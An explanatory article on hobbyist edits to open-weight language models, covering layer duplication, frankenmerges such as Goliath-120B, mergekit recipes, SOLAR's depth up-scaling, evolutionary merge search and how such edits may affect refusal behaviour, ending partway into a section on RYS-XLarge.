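# Layer duplication, frankenmerges and other hobbyist edits to open-weight language models

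## How a transformer's layers work and what hobbyists change

A language model has open weights when its developer publishes the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone with enough disk space can download, run and alter it. Hobbyists, many of whom share their work on the model-hosting site Hugging Face, repeat some of a model's layers, splice layers from two models into a taller one, delete layers, average the weights of several models, or move part of one model into another, often without further training. Many of the results are useless, but some work surprisingly well. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, note that merged models have reached the top of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models. The success of some rearrangements without further training is evidence about how transformers, the networks behind nearly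 all current language models, use their depth. The edits also carry a risk, because developers trained most of these models to refuse harmful requests, and that tendency may not survive when the layers are rearranged.

### From token to prediction

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. An embedding table turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 80 of them in Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from the vectors of earlier tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network), which processes each token's vector by itself. After the last layer, the output head normalises the final vector, multiplies it by a matrix to get one score for every token in the vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities (*A Geometric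 Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, 2026). The software picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

What matters for the edits is how a layer changes the vector:

```
x(l+1) = x(l) + F_l(x(l))
```

Here x(l) is the token's vector as it enters layer l, counting layers from 0, and F_l is everything that the layer computes. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, spell out F for the Llama and Qwen models. The layer rescales x to a standard size, runs attention on the result and adds the output to x. It then rescales the sum, runs the MLP and adds that output too. F is the two outputs together. (Strictly, F also depends on the vectors of earlier tokens, through attention. The shorthand leaves them out.)

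Since each layer adds to the vector and never replaces it, researchers call the running vector the residual stream, a name that *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) traces to Elhage and colleagues (2021). For a model with six layers, writing out the additions gives

```
x(6) = x(0) + F_0(x(0)) + F_1(x(1)) + F_2(x(2))
            + F_3(x(3)) + F_4(x(4)) + F_5(x(5))
```

Skipping layer 3 means setting x(4) equal to x(3). This removes one term from the sum and leaves the other five, although layers 4 and 5 now compute theirs from a somewhat different input. Running layer 3 twice adds a term. Neither edit causes an error, because the vector has the same width before and after every layer, but equal widths don't guarantee sensible output. The edited model has a chance of producing it because each layer adds to its input. If each layer replaced its input instead, deleting one would remove a whole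 stage of processing, and the next layer would get a vector in a format it wasn't trained on.

Skipping a layer disturbs the stream more when that layer would have added more to it. Csordás and colleagues measured each layer's contribution in Llama 3.1 70B by dividing the length of the layer's update by the length of the stream it joins. The ratio holds fairly steady through the first half of the model, drops sharply near the middle and rises again in the last few layers. Skipping a later layer barely altered what the layers after it computed, but it still mattered as much for the final prediction as skipping an early one.

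Training limits how far such edits can go, because gradient descent fits layer 10 only to the vectors that come out of layer 9. *LLM Neuroanatomy* (Ng, 2026), an account of layer-repeating experiments on a home computer, contrasts skipping a layer with jumping backwards. If a layer's immediate predecessor is removed, the layer still gets a vector that resembles familiar ones, because the residual stream carries forward the contributions of earlier layers. A layer that receives the output of a later layer gets a kind of input that never occurred in training. By this reasoning, a jump backwards should do much more harm than a skip, yet some models tolerate it.

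In *LLM Neuroanatomy II*, Ng proposes that the middle layers share one internal format that does not depend on the language of the text, while the first and last layers convert into and out of that format. This would explain why a vector can pass through the middle layers again without much mismatch. In the 64-layer Qwen3.5-27B, English and Chinese sentences with the same content had similar vectors between roughly layers 10 and 50. That comparison used only four sentences, so it illustrates the idea more than it tests it.

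### Checkpoints, instruct models and refusals

A checkpoint is one saved set of a model's weights. Developers of open-weight models commonly publish at least two. The base model comes from pretraining alone, which teaches it to predict the next token in a very large body of text. If it is given a question, it may answer or continue with more questions, as in an exam paper. The instruct model is the same network after post-training, a much shorter stage that teaches it to follow instructions.

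Safety tuning is part of this last stage. The developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests. This training adjusts the same weights that hold everything else the model has learned, and adds no separate filter to the downloaded file. (A company that serves a model over the internet can put filters around it, but those stay on its servers.) Deleting ten layers of an instruct model therefore also deletes whatever part of the safety tuning is in those layers, and averaging the model with another checkpoint dilutes the tuning by an amount that is hard to predict.

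Checking how much refusal behavior remains after an edit takes three measures. The refusal rate is the share of harmful prompts the model refuses. Over-refusal is the share of harmless prompts it refuses. Harmful compliance is the share of harmful prompts where it gives real help.

A bad model can score well on any one of these measures. A model that refuses everything has a perfect refusal rate and no harmful compliance, and only its 100 percent over-refusal rate reveals the problem. A model that answers everything has no over-refusal. Layer edits also often damage a model so badly that it emits strings of repeated words. Such a model neither refuses nor helps, so its over-refusal and harmful compliance are both zero, the ideal score, but its refusal rate is zero too. Ng describes rearranged models that fell into endless loops, including one that produced pages of "hahaha". A lower refusal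 rate after an edit can therefore mean either lost safeguards or a broken model, and someone has to read the replies to know which.

### The edits on a six-layer model

Take a model A with layers 0 to 5. A token's normal path is

```
0 → 1 → 2 → 3 → 4 → 5
```

Layer duplication makes the model run some of its own layers more than once. Repeating the block of layers 2 and 3 gives

```
0 → 1 → 2 → 3 → 2 → 3 → 4 → 5
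```

At the jump, layer 2 receives x(4) instead of the usual x(2). The two differ by exactly the updates that layers 2 and 3 have just made, so layer 2 now works on a vector that already contains its own output. Layer 4 has a milder version of the same problem because its input has been through layers 2 and 3 twice.

Some developers now train models to work this way from the start, a design known as looping. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a catalogue of model designs, lists GLM-5.4, dated November 2026, which runs 28 of its 78 layers twice. Hobbyists, by contrast, repeat layers in models that were not trained for a second pass.

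A frankenmerge stacks layers from two or more checkpoints without averaging them. With a second model B of the same shape, one possible path is

```
A0 → A1 → A2 → A3 → B2 → B3 → B4 → B5
```

The best-known frankenmerge, Goliath-120B, interleaves layers from two fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 70B. Sharing a base model presumably matters a good deal, because each model's layers have to work on vectors that the other's layers produced. When all the layers come from one model, the result is called a self-merge, or layer duplication.

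Depth pruning deletes layers. Without layers 3 and 4 the path is

```
0 → 1 → 2 → 5
```

and layer 5 gets x(3) in place of x(5).

Weight merging leaves the path alone and changes the numbers inside the layers. The simplest form is an average, which for every weight w in every layer reads

```
w_merged = ½ · w_A + ½ · w_B
```

Averaging models A and B turns a weight of 0.30 in A and 0.50 in B into 0.40. If the two models were trained separately from scratch, the result is generally noise. Song and Zheng explain that the units inside a network have no fixed order, so unit 17 in one network has no particular relation to unit 17 in another, and averaging them mixes unrelated things. Averaging works better for two models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint, because they have kept the order they inherited and their weights have usually not moved far apart. More elaborate recipes use task vectors,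 which are a fine-tuned model's weights minus those of the model it started from.

A graft moves a part of one model into another. Putting B's MLP into layer 3 of A leaves the path as it was and changes a single update:

```
F_3 = (attention output of A3) + (MLP output of B3)
```

Some grafts are much larger. The script *mergekit-moe* combines the attention weights of one model with the MLPs of several others to make a "mixture of experts", a model that sends each token through only some of its MLPs. Other hobbyists move whole vision modules from one model to another.

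Any of these edits can precede a short fine-tuning run to repair the damage, which practitioners call healing.

### What the edits cost to run

Running a model uses memory for its weights, computation for each token, and memory for the key-value cache. Attention compares each new token with all earlier ones. For every earlier token, each layer produces a key vector, used for the comparison, and a value vector, which holds the information to pass on. The software stores both in the cache to avoid recomputing them. The table shows weight memory, computation and cache memory, counted in layers, for the six-layer examples above.

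| Edit | Layers stored | Layers run per token | Layers cached |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Duplicate layers 2 and 3, real copies | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Duplicate layers 2 and 3, pointers | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Stack A0–A3 and B2–B5 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Delete layers 3 and 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Average A and B | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Put B's MLP into layer 3 of A | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The two rows for duplication differ in how the software repeats a layer. It can write a second copy of the weights into the file, or it can keep one copy in memory and point to it twice. In Ng's best-known experiment, copying seven layers took an 80-layer model from 72 to 78 billion parameters. At the usual two bytes per parameter, the copies need about 12 gigabytes more memory for weights, which pointers would avoid.

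They do not reduce computation, which rises by 7/80, or about 9 percent, or the size of the cache. In *The Dynamic World of LLM Runtime Memory*, Denneman (2026) calculates that the cache of Llama 3.1 70B, which also has 80 layers, takes 327,680 bytes per token, or 4,096 bytes per layer. Seven extra layers would therefore add a little under one gigabyte for a prompt of 32,768 tokens. The much smaller Qwen3 8B also uses 4,096 bytes per layer on Raschka's figures, because the cache depends on the number and size of the key and value vectors, not on the total number of weights.

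The two passes share weights but need separate caches, because the second pass starts from a different vector and so produces different keys and values. Silphendio (2024), a hobbyist, wrote a short script for rearranging layers while a model is loaded, and warned that the repeated layers wrongly shared a cache, which made the model "even more demented than a frankenmerge". A corrected script, Silphendio's *Create LLM slices at runtime with exllamav2*, rebuilds the cache for the new arrangement and credits Ng with pointing out that this was necessary. Its example runs layers 0 to 13 of the small model TinyLlama and then layers 8 to 21, for a total of 28 steps from 22 layers.

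Looped models from AI labs also need extra cache memory for repeated layers. Inkling 2 Mini has 24 distinct layers and runs the middle 12 three times, for a total of 48 layer applications. Its listed cache of 192 KiB per token is 4 KiB per application. GLM-5.4 avoids most of the extra memory because its second pass reuses the keys and values from the first and keeps its own only for a window of 128 recent tokens.

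Pointers have two practical drawbacks. The program that runs the model has to support them, and the ordinary Hugging Face file format does not rely on that support, so Ng first published the Qwen3.5-27B variants with real copies. Fine-tuning also undoes the saving, because once training changes the second copy of a layer but not the first, each needs its own storage. Ng suggests fine-tuning only the two layers on either side of the backward jump and leaving the rest as pointers.

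### mergekit

Most of the spliced and averaged models on Hugging Face are made with one program, Arcee AI's *mergekit*. Its repository dates from August 2023 and was still being worked on in October 2026, according to *awesome-llama*, Ecosyste.ms' index of software projects. *Arcee's MergeKit* (Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues, 2024) reports that thousands of models have been made with it. The program spread partly because it needs little hardware. It loads only the weights that the current step requires, so a laptop without a graphics card can assemble a model too large for it to run. It is also free software. Arcee returned it to the LGPL in October 2025 after a period under a more restrictive licence. *Mergekit Returns To Its Roots* (Atkins, 2025) explains that Arcee did so because the custom terms were putting developers off.

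The user writes no code, only a short configuration file in YAML, a plain-text format for settings. This one produces the duplicated six-layer model from above:

```
slices:
  - sources:
      - model: example/model-A
        layer_range: [0, 4]
  - sources:
      - model: example/model-A
        layer_range: [2, 6]
merge_method: passthrough
dtype: bfloat16
```

Each slice specifies a source model and a range of layers, and mergekit stacks the slices in the order given. The range includes its first number and excludes its last, so [0, 4] means layers 0 to 3. The method `passthrough` copies weights unchanged, and `dtype` sets the number format. Replacing the second `model-A` with `model-B` makes the frankenmerge, and changing the ranges to [0, 3] and [5, 6] instead makes the pruned model.

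To average two models, the user puts both in the same slice and chooses a different merge method. An example in Arcee AI's *Start YAML Merge* blends two 40-layer models, orca_mini_v3_13b and Platypus2-13B, in proportions that vary with depth. At the bottom of the stack, the attention weights come entirely from orca_mini and the MLP weights entirely from Platypus2. At the top, the sources are reversed. The file contains no explanation for these proportions, which is fairly typical of merge files.

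The recipe fits in a dozen lines, so people can easily copy, adjust and republish one another's files. When a merge finishes, mergekit also drafts a description page for the new model, ready to upload. None of these basic steps runs the merged model, so nobody learns whether merging changed what it refuses unless the uploader or someone who downloads it later tests it.

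## Goliath-120B and SOLAR: stacking copied layers into a larger model

In late 2023, two projects each built a larger language model by stacking layers copied from smaller ones. Goliath-120B, by the Hugging Face user alpindale, interleaves layers from two fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 70B in a stack of 137 layers. *Goliath 120B* (2023), its listing on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to models, dates the release to 10 November. In December, the Korean company Upstage AI released SOLAR 10.7B, which overlaps two copies of Mistral 7B. Upstage pretrained the stack further so that the layers could adjust to their new arrangement, while Goliath got no training after the merge.

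### Goliath's nine slices

*Goliath 120B*, alpindale's description page for the model, lists nine slices that alternate between the two fine-tunes, Xwin and Euryale. Mergekit leaves out the last number of a range, so 0–16 means layers 0 to 15.

| Source | Range in the recipe | Layers that run | Count | Jump back on entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xwin | 0–16 | 0 to 15 | 16 | none |
| Euryale | 8–24 | 8 to 23 | 16 | 8 |
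| Xwin | 17–32 | 17 to 31 | 15 | 7 |
| Euryale | 25–40 | 25 to 39 | 15 | 7 |
| Xwin | 33–48 | 33 to 47 | 15 | 7 |
| Euryale | 41–56 | 41 to 55 | 15 | 7 |
| Xwin | 49–64 | 49 to 63 | 15 | 7 |
| Euryale | 57–72 | 57 to 71 | 15 | 7 |
| Xwin | 65–80 | 65 to 79 | 15 | 7 |

By the end of the top row, a token's vector has passed through Xwin's layers 0 to 15. In Xwin it would go next to layer 16, but in Goliath it goes to Euryale's layer 8, which normally receives the output of Euryale's layer 7. Euryale's layer 8 therefore gets a vector that already includes the updates from Xwin's layers 8 to 15. The path jumps back eight layers here and seven at each of the other seven seams. These jumps add 57 layers to the usual 80, for a total of 137.

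Layers 16, 32, 48 and 64 of Xwin and layers 24, 40 and 56 of Euryale are missing from Goliath, apparently by accident. Euryale's first eight and last eight layers are also missing, but by design. Someone who thought the range 0–16 included layer 16 would start the next Xwin slice at 17. The accidental gaps probably did little harm, because the other model supplies a layer at each of those seven depths.

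Goliath's size follows from the dimensions of Llama 2 70B. Its vectors have 8,192 numbers, its MLPs widen them to 28,672, and its key and value vectors have 1,024 numbers each. Its vocabulary has 32,000 tokens.

```
attention       2 × 8192 × 8192 + 2 × 8192 × 1024  =  151 million
MLP             3 × 8192 × 28672                   =  705 million
one layer                                          ≈  856 million

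137 layers      137 × 0.856 billion                ≈  117.2 billion
embedding table and output matrix
                2 × 32000 × 8192                   ≈    0.5 billion
total                                              ≈  117.7 billion
```

Hugging Face lists Goliath at 118 billion parameters, so the "120B" in its name is rounded up. Each parent model has 80 layers and about 69 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, Goliath needs about 235 gigabytes for its weights, compared with 138 for either parent.

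Xwin supplies both ends of the stack, so alpindale expected Goliath to work best with Xwin's prompt format. Putting Xwin in front may have been lucky. In *Downscaling the `Q_q` and `W_k` matrices for repeated layers in franken-merges*, a Hugging Face discussion that jukofyork started, the hobbyist ChuckMcSneed describes replacing stretches of several Llama 2 fine-tunes with the corresponding layers of the base model. On ChuckMcSneed's private benchmark, Xwin was "front-heavy" and Euryale "end-heavy", and every model got worse when its middle layers were replaced this way. ChuckMcSneed suspected that Goliath would have been poor with Euryale in front.

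The "Benchmarks" section of Goliath's page has no results, only the words "Coming soon". Ng later used Goliath's backward jumps as a clue in designing RYS-XLarge, which repeats one block of a single model and was benchmarked.

### Copies of the recipe, and self-merges

Other hobbyists reused Goliath's layer ranges with different models. In *miquliz-120b-GGUF*, wolfram copies the ranges exactly but replaces Xwin with miqu-1-70b and Euryale with lzlv_70b, so miquliz-120b skips the same layers as Goliath. wolfram gives no test results for it, and warns that miqu is a leaked model from the French company Mistral AI and has no licence.

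A self-merge uses layers from only one model. For *miqu-1-120b*, wolfram stacked seven overlapping 20-layer slices of miqu (0–20, 10–30, and so on up to 60–80). Layers 10 to 69 run twice and the other twenty run once, for a total of 140. At each of the six joins between slices, the sequence jumps back ten layers. mlabonne applied the same seven ranges to Meta's Llama 3 70B Instruct to make *Meta-Llama-3-120B-Instruct*.

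The only evaluation on the miqu-1-120b page is a review by a Reddit user, who called the model "slow as Christmas but it's SO GOOD". For the parent model, Featherless' *miqu 1 70b sf* lists an average of 76.59 on the Open LLM Leaderboard and 67.70 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Running the same tests on the self-merge would have shown whether the 60 extra layers improved anything, but wolfram doesn't report any scores from them.

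mlabonne was more guarded about the Llama 3 version, recommending it for creative writing and warning that it "struggles in other tasks". It sometimes made typos, liked capital letters and was "generally quite unhinged". The evaluation consists mostly of links to other people's posts on social media, three of them about writing or reasoning, plus sample outputs from a creative-writing test.

Reports like these are decent evidence that a model produces coherent text, which is not trivial for a stack with six or eight backward jumps, but poor evidence that it beats its parent. The reviewer knows which model is answering, chooses the prompts, and usually doesn't run the same prompts on the parent with the same settings. The problem is worse for creative writing, because a slightly damaged model picks less predictable words, which a reader may well enjoy.

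### Scaling queries and keys by 1/√2

jukofyork's discussion began with a proposal for making repeated layers less disruptive. To decide how much attention one token pays to another, a layer computes the dot product of a query vector and a key vector. A function called softmax turns these scores into shares that add up to one. The proposal multiplies the matrices that produce queries and keys by 1/√2 ≈ 0.7071 in every repeated layer. Since each score is a product of the two, all the scores halve.

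Halving the attention scores spreads attention more evenly. If three earlier tokens have scores of 4, 2 and 0, softmax gives the highest-scoring token 87 percent of the attention; halving the scores to 2, 1 and 0 reduces its share to 67 percent. jukofyork reasoned that a repeated layer should take a "bird's eye view" of the text on its first pass and focus on details on the second. The original recipe softened attention on both passes, so it didn't quite match this idea.

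It also did not deal directly with what jukofyork called "overshoot", in which two copies of a layer add two updates to the residual stream, although the later layers were trained with only one. Softer attention can reduce the overshoot only if the values it blends partly cancel. A revised recipe therefore multiplied the updates of both copies by √½. If the two updates are equally long and at right angles to each other, their scaled sum is exactly as long as a single normal update. If they point the same way, the sum is still 41 percent too long. The revision kept the query-key scaling on only the first copy in self-merges, and dropped that scaling for merges of different models because it "just causes them to get dumber".

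The tests of the original recipe were informal and came out mixed:

- jukofyork tried riddles on a scaled miqu self-merge and found it smarter than the unscaled one. The answers were better than the reasoning. In one riddle Betty is the parent of Brenda and Joe, Joe is the parent of Charles, and the question is how Brenda is related to Charles. The model correctly answered "aunt", after deducing that Joe must be Charles's mother.
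- ChuckMcSneed tested scaled versions of two models. The miqu self-merge had a larger vocabulary and was less wordy, but repeated itself in poems and was perhaps "a bit dumber". Scaled Goliath had "severe brain damage".
- A third hobbyist, divinetaco, tried four scaling factors on another 120B merge. Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, did not change, yet the replies did, and the two lowest factors made them worse.

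divinetaco's result is a warning about cheap automatic checks, since perplexity missed damage that a reader could see. Readers have the opposite weakness. jukofyork noticed that shrinking the updates of repeated layers further could break a model and make it repeat itself, but could also add "slightly unhinged" novelties to its stories. The revised miqu self-merge beat Goliath at writing in jukofyork's opinion, on a bank of ten prompts. Ten prompts that the inventor of a method chose and judged can't settle whether the method works.

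### The Qwen3.5 stack of 2026

In April 2026 the developer Kyle Hessling made a newer frankenmerge by stacking two fine-tunes of Qwen3.5-9B, both by the hobbyist Jackrong, into a model with 64 layers and about 18 billion parameters. Shah (2026), in *Frankenstein AI outperforms rival models*, reported that it had beaten a 35-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. Hessling's own description, which the user botp reposted in *Qwopus GLM 18B Merged GGUF*, makes the result look more modest.

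Hessling stacked all 32 layers of one model before all 32 of the other, without interleaving them. At the seam, a vector ready for the output head enters a layer that normally receives token embeddings, a jump back of 32 layers. Surprisingly, the unrepaired stack still passed 39 of Hessling's 44 tests, although it sometimes produced garbled code with missing brackets.

Healing took about 14 hours on one consumer graphics card. It used QLoRA, which trains a small set of added weights while the original ones stay compressed and fixed. After 1,000 steps on reasoning, programming and chat data, the score rose from 39 to 40.

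| Model | Tests passed (of 44) | Tokens per second | File size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwopus 9B, one of the parents | 41 | 126 | 5.3 GB |
| Stack of 18B, healed | 40 | 66 | 9.2 GB |
| Qwen 3.6 35B, from Alibaba | 38 | 174 | 22 GB |

The parent beat the stack, ran almost twice as fast and took up little more than half the space. The headline comparison with Alibaba's model rests on two tests. If we treat the 44 tests as a random sample of similar tasks, chance alone would typically move a score of 40 by about two in either direction. All three models passed eighteen of the tests, so those tests could not separate them. The results do show that the stack was still a working model, more clearly than any chat review of Goliath did.

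Hessling also took the fall in training loss, from 1.02 to 0.62, as confirmation that the seam had caused errors. But fine-tuning on new data normally lowers a model's loss, with or without a seam. Fine-tuning the 9B parent on the same data would have shown how much of the fall was due to the stacking. In a further test of web-page generation, the scores for the six pages add up to 70 of 71 checks, but the stated total is 62 of 63.

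### Searching for a path automatically

Makers of frankenmerges mostly guessed which layer ranges to use or copied someone else's. In *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (2024), Akiba, Shing and colleagues at Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, used a search instead. They wanted a model that could solve maths problems in Japanese, so they merged a Japanese model, Shisa Gamma, with two English maths models, WizardMath and Abel. All three were fine-tuned from Mistral 7B.

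Two 32-layer models have 64 layers in total. If a path has 60 steps and each step may use any of the 64 layers or none, there are 65^60 possible paths, or about 10^109. Early trials suggested that many of them performed poorly, especially those with repeated or shuffled early layers. Akiba and colleagues therefore listed the layers in a fixed order, all of model A and then all of model B, and joined three copies of this list end to end. They searched only over which of the 192 entries to include, which still leaves 2^192 combinations, or roughly 6 × 10^57.

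The search also adjusted a scaling factor for each jump, which multiplies the vector before it enters a layer that wasn't trained to receive it. An evolutionary algorithm called CMA-ES generated 128 candidates per round, scored them on Japanese maths problems and shifted the next round towards the best. It tried 12,800 candidates over 100 rounds. The final test used 250 separate problems, and an answer counted only if the number was right and the reasoning was in Japanese.

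| Model | Size | Japanese maths (%) | General Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shisa Gamma | 7B | 9.6 | 66.1 |
| Abel | 7B | 30.0 | 56.5 |
| Frankenmerge without search | 9B | 0.0 | 16.1 |
| Layer path found by search, Abel and Shisa Gamma | 10B | 36.4 | 53.2 |
| Abel fine-tuned on the search problems | 7B | 40.0 | 52.8 |
| Weight merge of all three models, tuned by search | 7B | 52.0 | 70.5 |
| The same weight merge plus a searched layer path | 10B | 55.2 | 66.2 |

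The frankenmerge built with a standard recipe got every problem wrong, so search clearly made stacking work better. It is less clear that stacking was worthwhile. Ordinary fine-tuning of Abel on the same problems did better than the path found by search and added no layers. Averaging weights did better still. Adding a path on top of the weight merge solved eight more of the 250 problems, a gain of 3.2 points, but lowered the general Japanese score by 4.3 points.

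The best path ran through nearly all of its first model in the usual order and only then alternated between the two. In a repeat of the experiment with 13-billion-parameter models, a weight merge alone scored 31.2. Adding a searched path raised the score to 34.0 with the scaling factors, but lowered it to 26.4 without them. Jumping between models evidently does damage that rescaling can partly repair. Akiba and colleagues add that the repair fails if one model has had much more fine-tuning than the other, perhaps because their internal vectors have become too different.

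Part of the gain came from leaving layers out. One 13B path skipped layer 30 of the maths model MetaMath. Deleting only that layer, without any stacking, raised MetaMath's score from 8 to 10 percent. Other improvements seem to have come from the added Japanese layers, which moved the output towards Japanese when the maths model had reasoned correctly in English.

Akiba and colleagues also used the procedure to combine Shisa Gamma with LLaVA 1.6, an English model that answers questions about images. On 500 Japanese questions about images, the searched path scored 16.8, compared with 14.3 for LLaVA alone and 7.3 for a plain stack. *Black-Box Optimization of Mixed Binary-Continuous Variables*, a 2026 follow-up, notes that nobody had formally analysed the structure of this search problem, which makes it hard to say why some algorithms succeed at it. Song and Zheng think Bayesian optimisation,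 which needs fewer trials, is better suited to tuning the numbers once the path is fixed.

### SOLAR: stack first, then keep training

Upstage's method, depth up-scaling, accepts that stacking does damage and relies on training to undo it. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *SOLAR 10.7B*, began with Mistral 7B, a base model with 32 layers, and made a second copy. They removed the last eight layers from one copy and the first eight from the other, and joined the remaining 24 and 24:

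```
0 → 1 → ... → 23 → 8 → 9 → ... → 31
```

Joining two copies of an n-layer model, with m layers cut from each, gives 2(n − m) layers, here 2 × (32 − 8) = 48. Layers 8 to 23 appear twice. One Mistral layer has about 218 million parameters, so the 16 extra layers increase the model from 7.2 to 10.7 billion parameters. Kim and colleagues chose 48 layers because of the hardware available, and say they did not establish that cutting eight layers was the best choice. They also credit a hobbyist, Undi95, with building a model the same way at the same time. Undi95 had helped alpindale with the proportions for Goliath.

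Kim and colleagues removed the sixteen layers to reduce the mismatch where the two copies join. Stacking two complete copies would feed the output of layer 31 into layer 0, as in Hessling's stack. With the layers removed, the output of layer 23 enters layer 8. They reasoned that training would repair this smaller mismatch faster, but they did not test a stack of two complete copies.

The stack was worse than Mistral 7B at first but recovered quickly during continued pretraining. It then averaged 66.04 on the six tests of the Open LLM Leaderboard, against 60.97 for Mistral 7B. Its GSM8K score rose from 37.83 to 55.50, while its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose only from 64.16 to 65.48. Kim and colleagues did not give the original 32-layer model the same additional training, so their figures can't show how much of the gain came from the new layers rather than the new data.

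Developers still use the method. *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026) describes a Korean and English model that was enlarged this way, but with a different rule for choosing which layers to copy. Its developers compared the vector entering each layer with the vector leaving it and favoured layers that barely changed its direction. Layers 7 to 29 all qualified. Copying such layers is safe because they change their input so little, but for the same reason the copies add little at first.

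### LLaMA Pro: added layers that start by doing nothing

The initial damage is avoidable. *LLaMA Pro* (2024) inserts copied layers whose updates are exactly zero at the start. Attention and the MLP each finish by multiplying their result by a matrix. If both matrices contain only zeros, then for any input

```
attention output = 0,   MLP output = 0
x(l+1) = x(l) + 0 = x(l)
```

The new layer passes the vector on unchanged, so the enlarged model gives the same output as the original. The layer's other weights are ordinary copies.

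A layer that outputs zero can still be trained if the zeros are in its final matrix. The gradient of that matrix depends on the vector that enters it, which isn't zero, so training can change the matrix on the first step. The rest of the layer starts to learn after that. Putting the zeros in the normalisation at the start of the MLP would block learning there, because the MLP in a Llama model multiplies two quantities computed from its input. When both are zero, a small change in either still gives a product of zero.

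*Scaling depth capacity via zero/one-layer model expansion* (2025) supports this with experiments. Plain copies caused a jump in the training loss. Copies with a zeroed final matrix avoided the jump and learned just as fast, but copies with zeroed normalisation learned poorly.

*Optimal Transport Depth Up-Scaling* (2025) applies both approaches to the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B, expanding it to 48 layers each time. SOLAR's method joins the bottom 24 layers to the top 24 and trains the whole model. LLaMA Pro's method inserts one new layer after every two original ones and trains only the 16 new layers.

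### Whether grown models use their extra depth

Copying layers and then training the model could still be wasteful if it makes little use of the new layers. Csordás and colleagues had found that the later layers of ordinary models contribute comparatively little to what comes after them. Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025) examined whether models that grow during training share this weakness in *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* They trained small models of 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters from scratch. At intervals they inserted a copy of four middle layers and continued training, until the larger model had 24 layers. They compared two methods of growing models this way, MIDAS and their own variant LIDAS, with models that had their full depth from the start.

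The grown models did use their late layers. Kapl and colleagues read out a prediction after every layer to see when the model reached its answer. On a synthetic task that involves tracking the values of variables, the ordinary 1.7B model reached its final accuracy by layer 18, while the grown ones kept improving until the last layer. The grown models were also better at reasoning, scoring 16.1 percent (MIDAS) and 18.6 percent (LIDAS) on maths word problems, compared with 13.8 percent for the ordinary model. All three predicted ordinary text about equally well. Growing sped up training by 29 percent, because the model had fewer layers for part of it.

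When Kapl and colleagues swapped neighbouring blocks of four layers in the middle of the network, the grown models lost relatively little, while the ordinary model deteriorated quickly. Swapping blocks of eight reduced the ordinary model to guessing. But reversing the order of four layers hurt the grown model badly. Copying seems to have turned each block into a small routine whose layers must run in a fixed order, with the model running several variants of that routine one after another. Kapl and colleagues compare this to looping without shared weights.

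Similar traces appear in models that process images. In *Growing to See* (2026), the weights of copied layers gradually became less alike during training, but recurring attention patterns remained visible. The copied layers evidently perform related functions even after their weights diverge.

Where developers insert the copies may matter less. *InfiX-V1* (2026) compares stacking with interposition, which puts each copy directly after its original, and finds no clear advantage for interposition. Interposition also disrupts hybrid models, which alternate layers that attend only to recent tokens with layers that attend to the whole text. Duplicating each layer in place breaks this pattern by putting two layers of the same kind side by side. InfiX-V1 uses stacking.

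These findings support growing a network as a way to train it. They do not justify Goliath's method, because its copied layers were never trained further and so could not learn new functions. They apply only loosely to SOLAR, because Kapl and colleagues started with a very shallow network and enlarged it repeatedly, whereas Upstage enlarged a finished model once.

### Refusals before and after stacking

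No maker of an untrained stack described here published rates of refusal, over-refusal or harmful compliance for the stack or its parents. The rates for Goliath's parents, Xwin and Euryale, are unknown. Both are community fine-tunes, so results for Meta's chat version of Llama 2 do not carry over to them.

Meta-Llama-3-120B-Instruct would have been the easiest case for testing how layer duplication affects refusals, because its parent is an official instruct model that Meta trained to refuse harmful requests. The merge kept all 80 of the parent's layers with their weights unchanged, so it deleted none of the safety tuning. But 60 layers now run twice, partly on inputs they never received in training, which could strengthen refusals, weaken them or make them erratic. Giving both models the same harmful and harmless prompts would have shown which, but mlabonne reports no such test. "Unhinged"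 describes the model's style and is not reliable evidence about its refusals.

The closest thing to a measurement is ChuckMcSneed's remark that the miqu self-merge with scaled queries and keys was "a bit less censored" than the ordinary 120B version. ChuckMcSneed gave no prompts or counts, and also listed repetition and a possible loss of intelligence. Hessling warned users that the Qwen3.5 stack had not had a comprehensive safety evaluation. Akiba and colleagues state that their study did not cover alignment.

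SOLAR differs because Upstage started from a base model, which had no safety tuning to lose. Any refusals by SOLAR 10.7B-Instruct must come mainly from the post-training Upstage added after the stacking, which used general instruction data, general preference data and a large amount of synthetic maths. Kim and colleagues tested the result on the same six leaderboard benchmarks. The closest to safety is TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and SOLAR's score on it rose from 45.04 to 71.43. None of the six measures how often a model refuses harmful requests, so SOLAR's refusal rate is also unknown.

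LLaMA Pro's zeroed layers could be used to separate the effect of stacking from the effect of training. An instruct model enlarged with them would at first produce identical outputs and so refuse exactly what it refused before. Any later change in its refusals would have to come from training. Refusals could change even if the old layers stayed frozen, because the new layers add their updates to the same residual stream that the old layers use to produce a refusal.

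## RYS-XLarge: repeating seven middle layers of Qwen2-72B

RYS-XLarge (RYS stands for "Repeat Your Self") tests whether a backward jump improves a model. Ng made one 80-layer model run seven of its middle layers twice, with all weights unchanged, and submitted the result to the Open LLM Leaderboard, where it took first place in 2024. This is a cleaner test than Goliath, which couldn't show whether the jump helped because it mixed two models and came without benchmark scores.

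The idea came partly from Goliath and partly from an oddity that Ng noticed in late 2023. Some chat models could read a question written in Base64, a code that turns text into seemingly random letters and digits, and reply correctly in the same code. This suggested that only the first and last layers deal with the format of the text, while the middle layers are used for reasoning. If so, running the middle layers twice might let the model do more reasoning before it answers.

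### Searching with 32 questions

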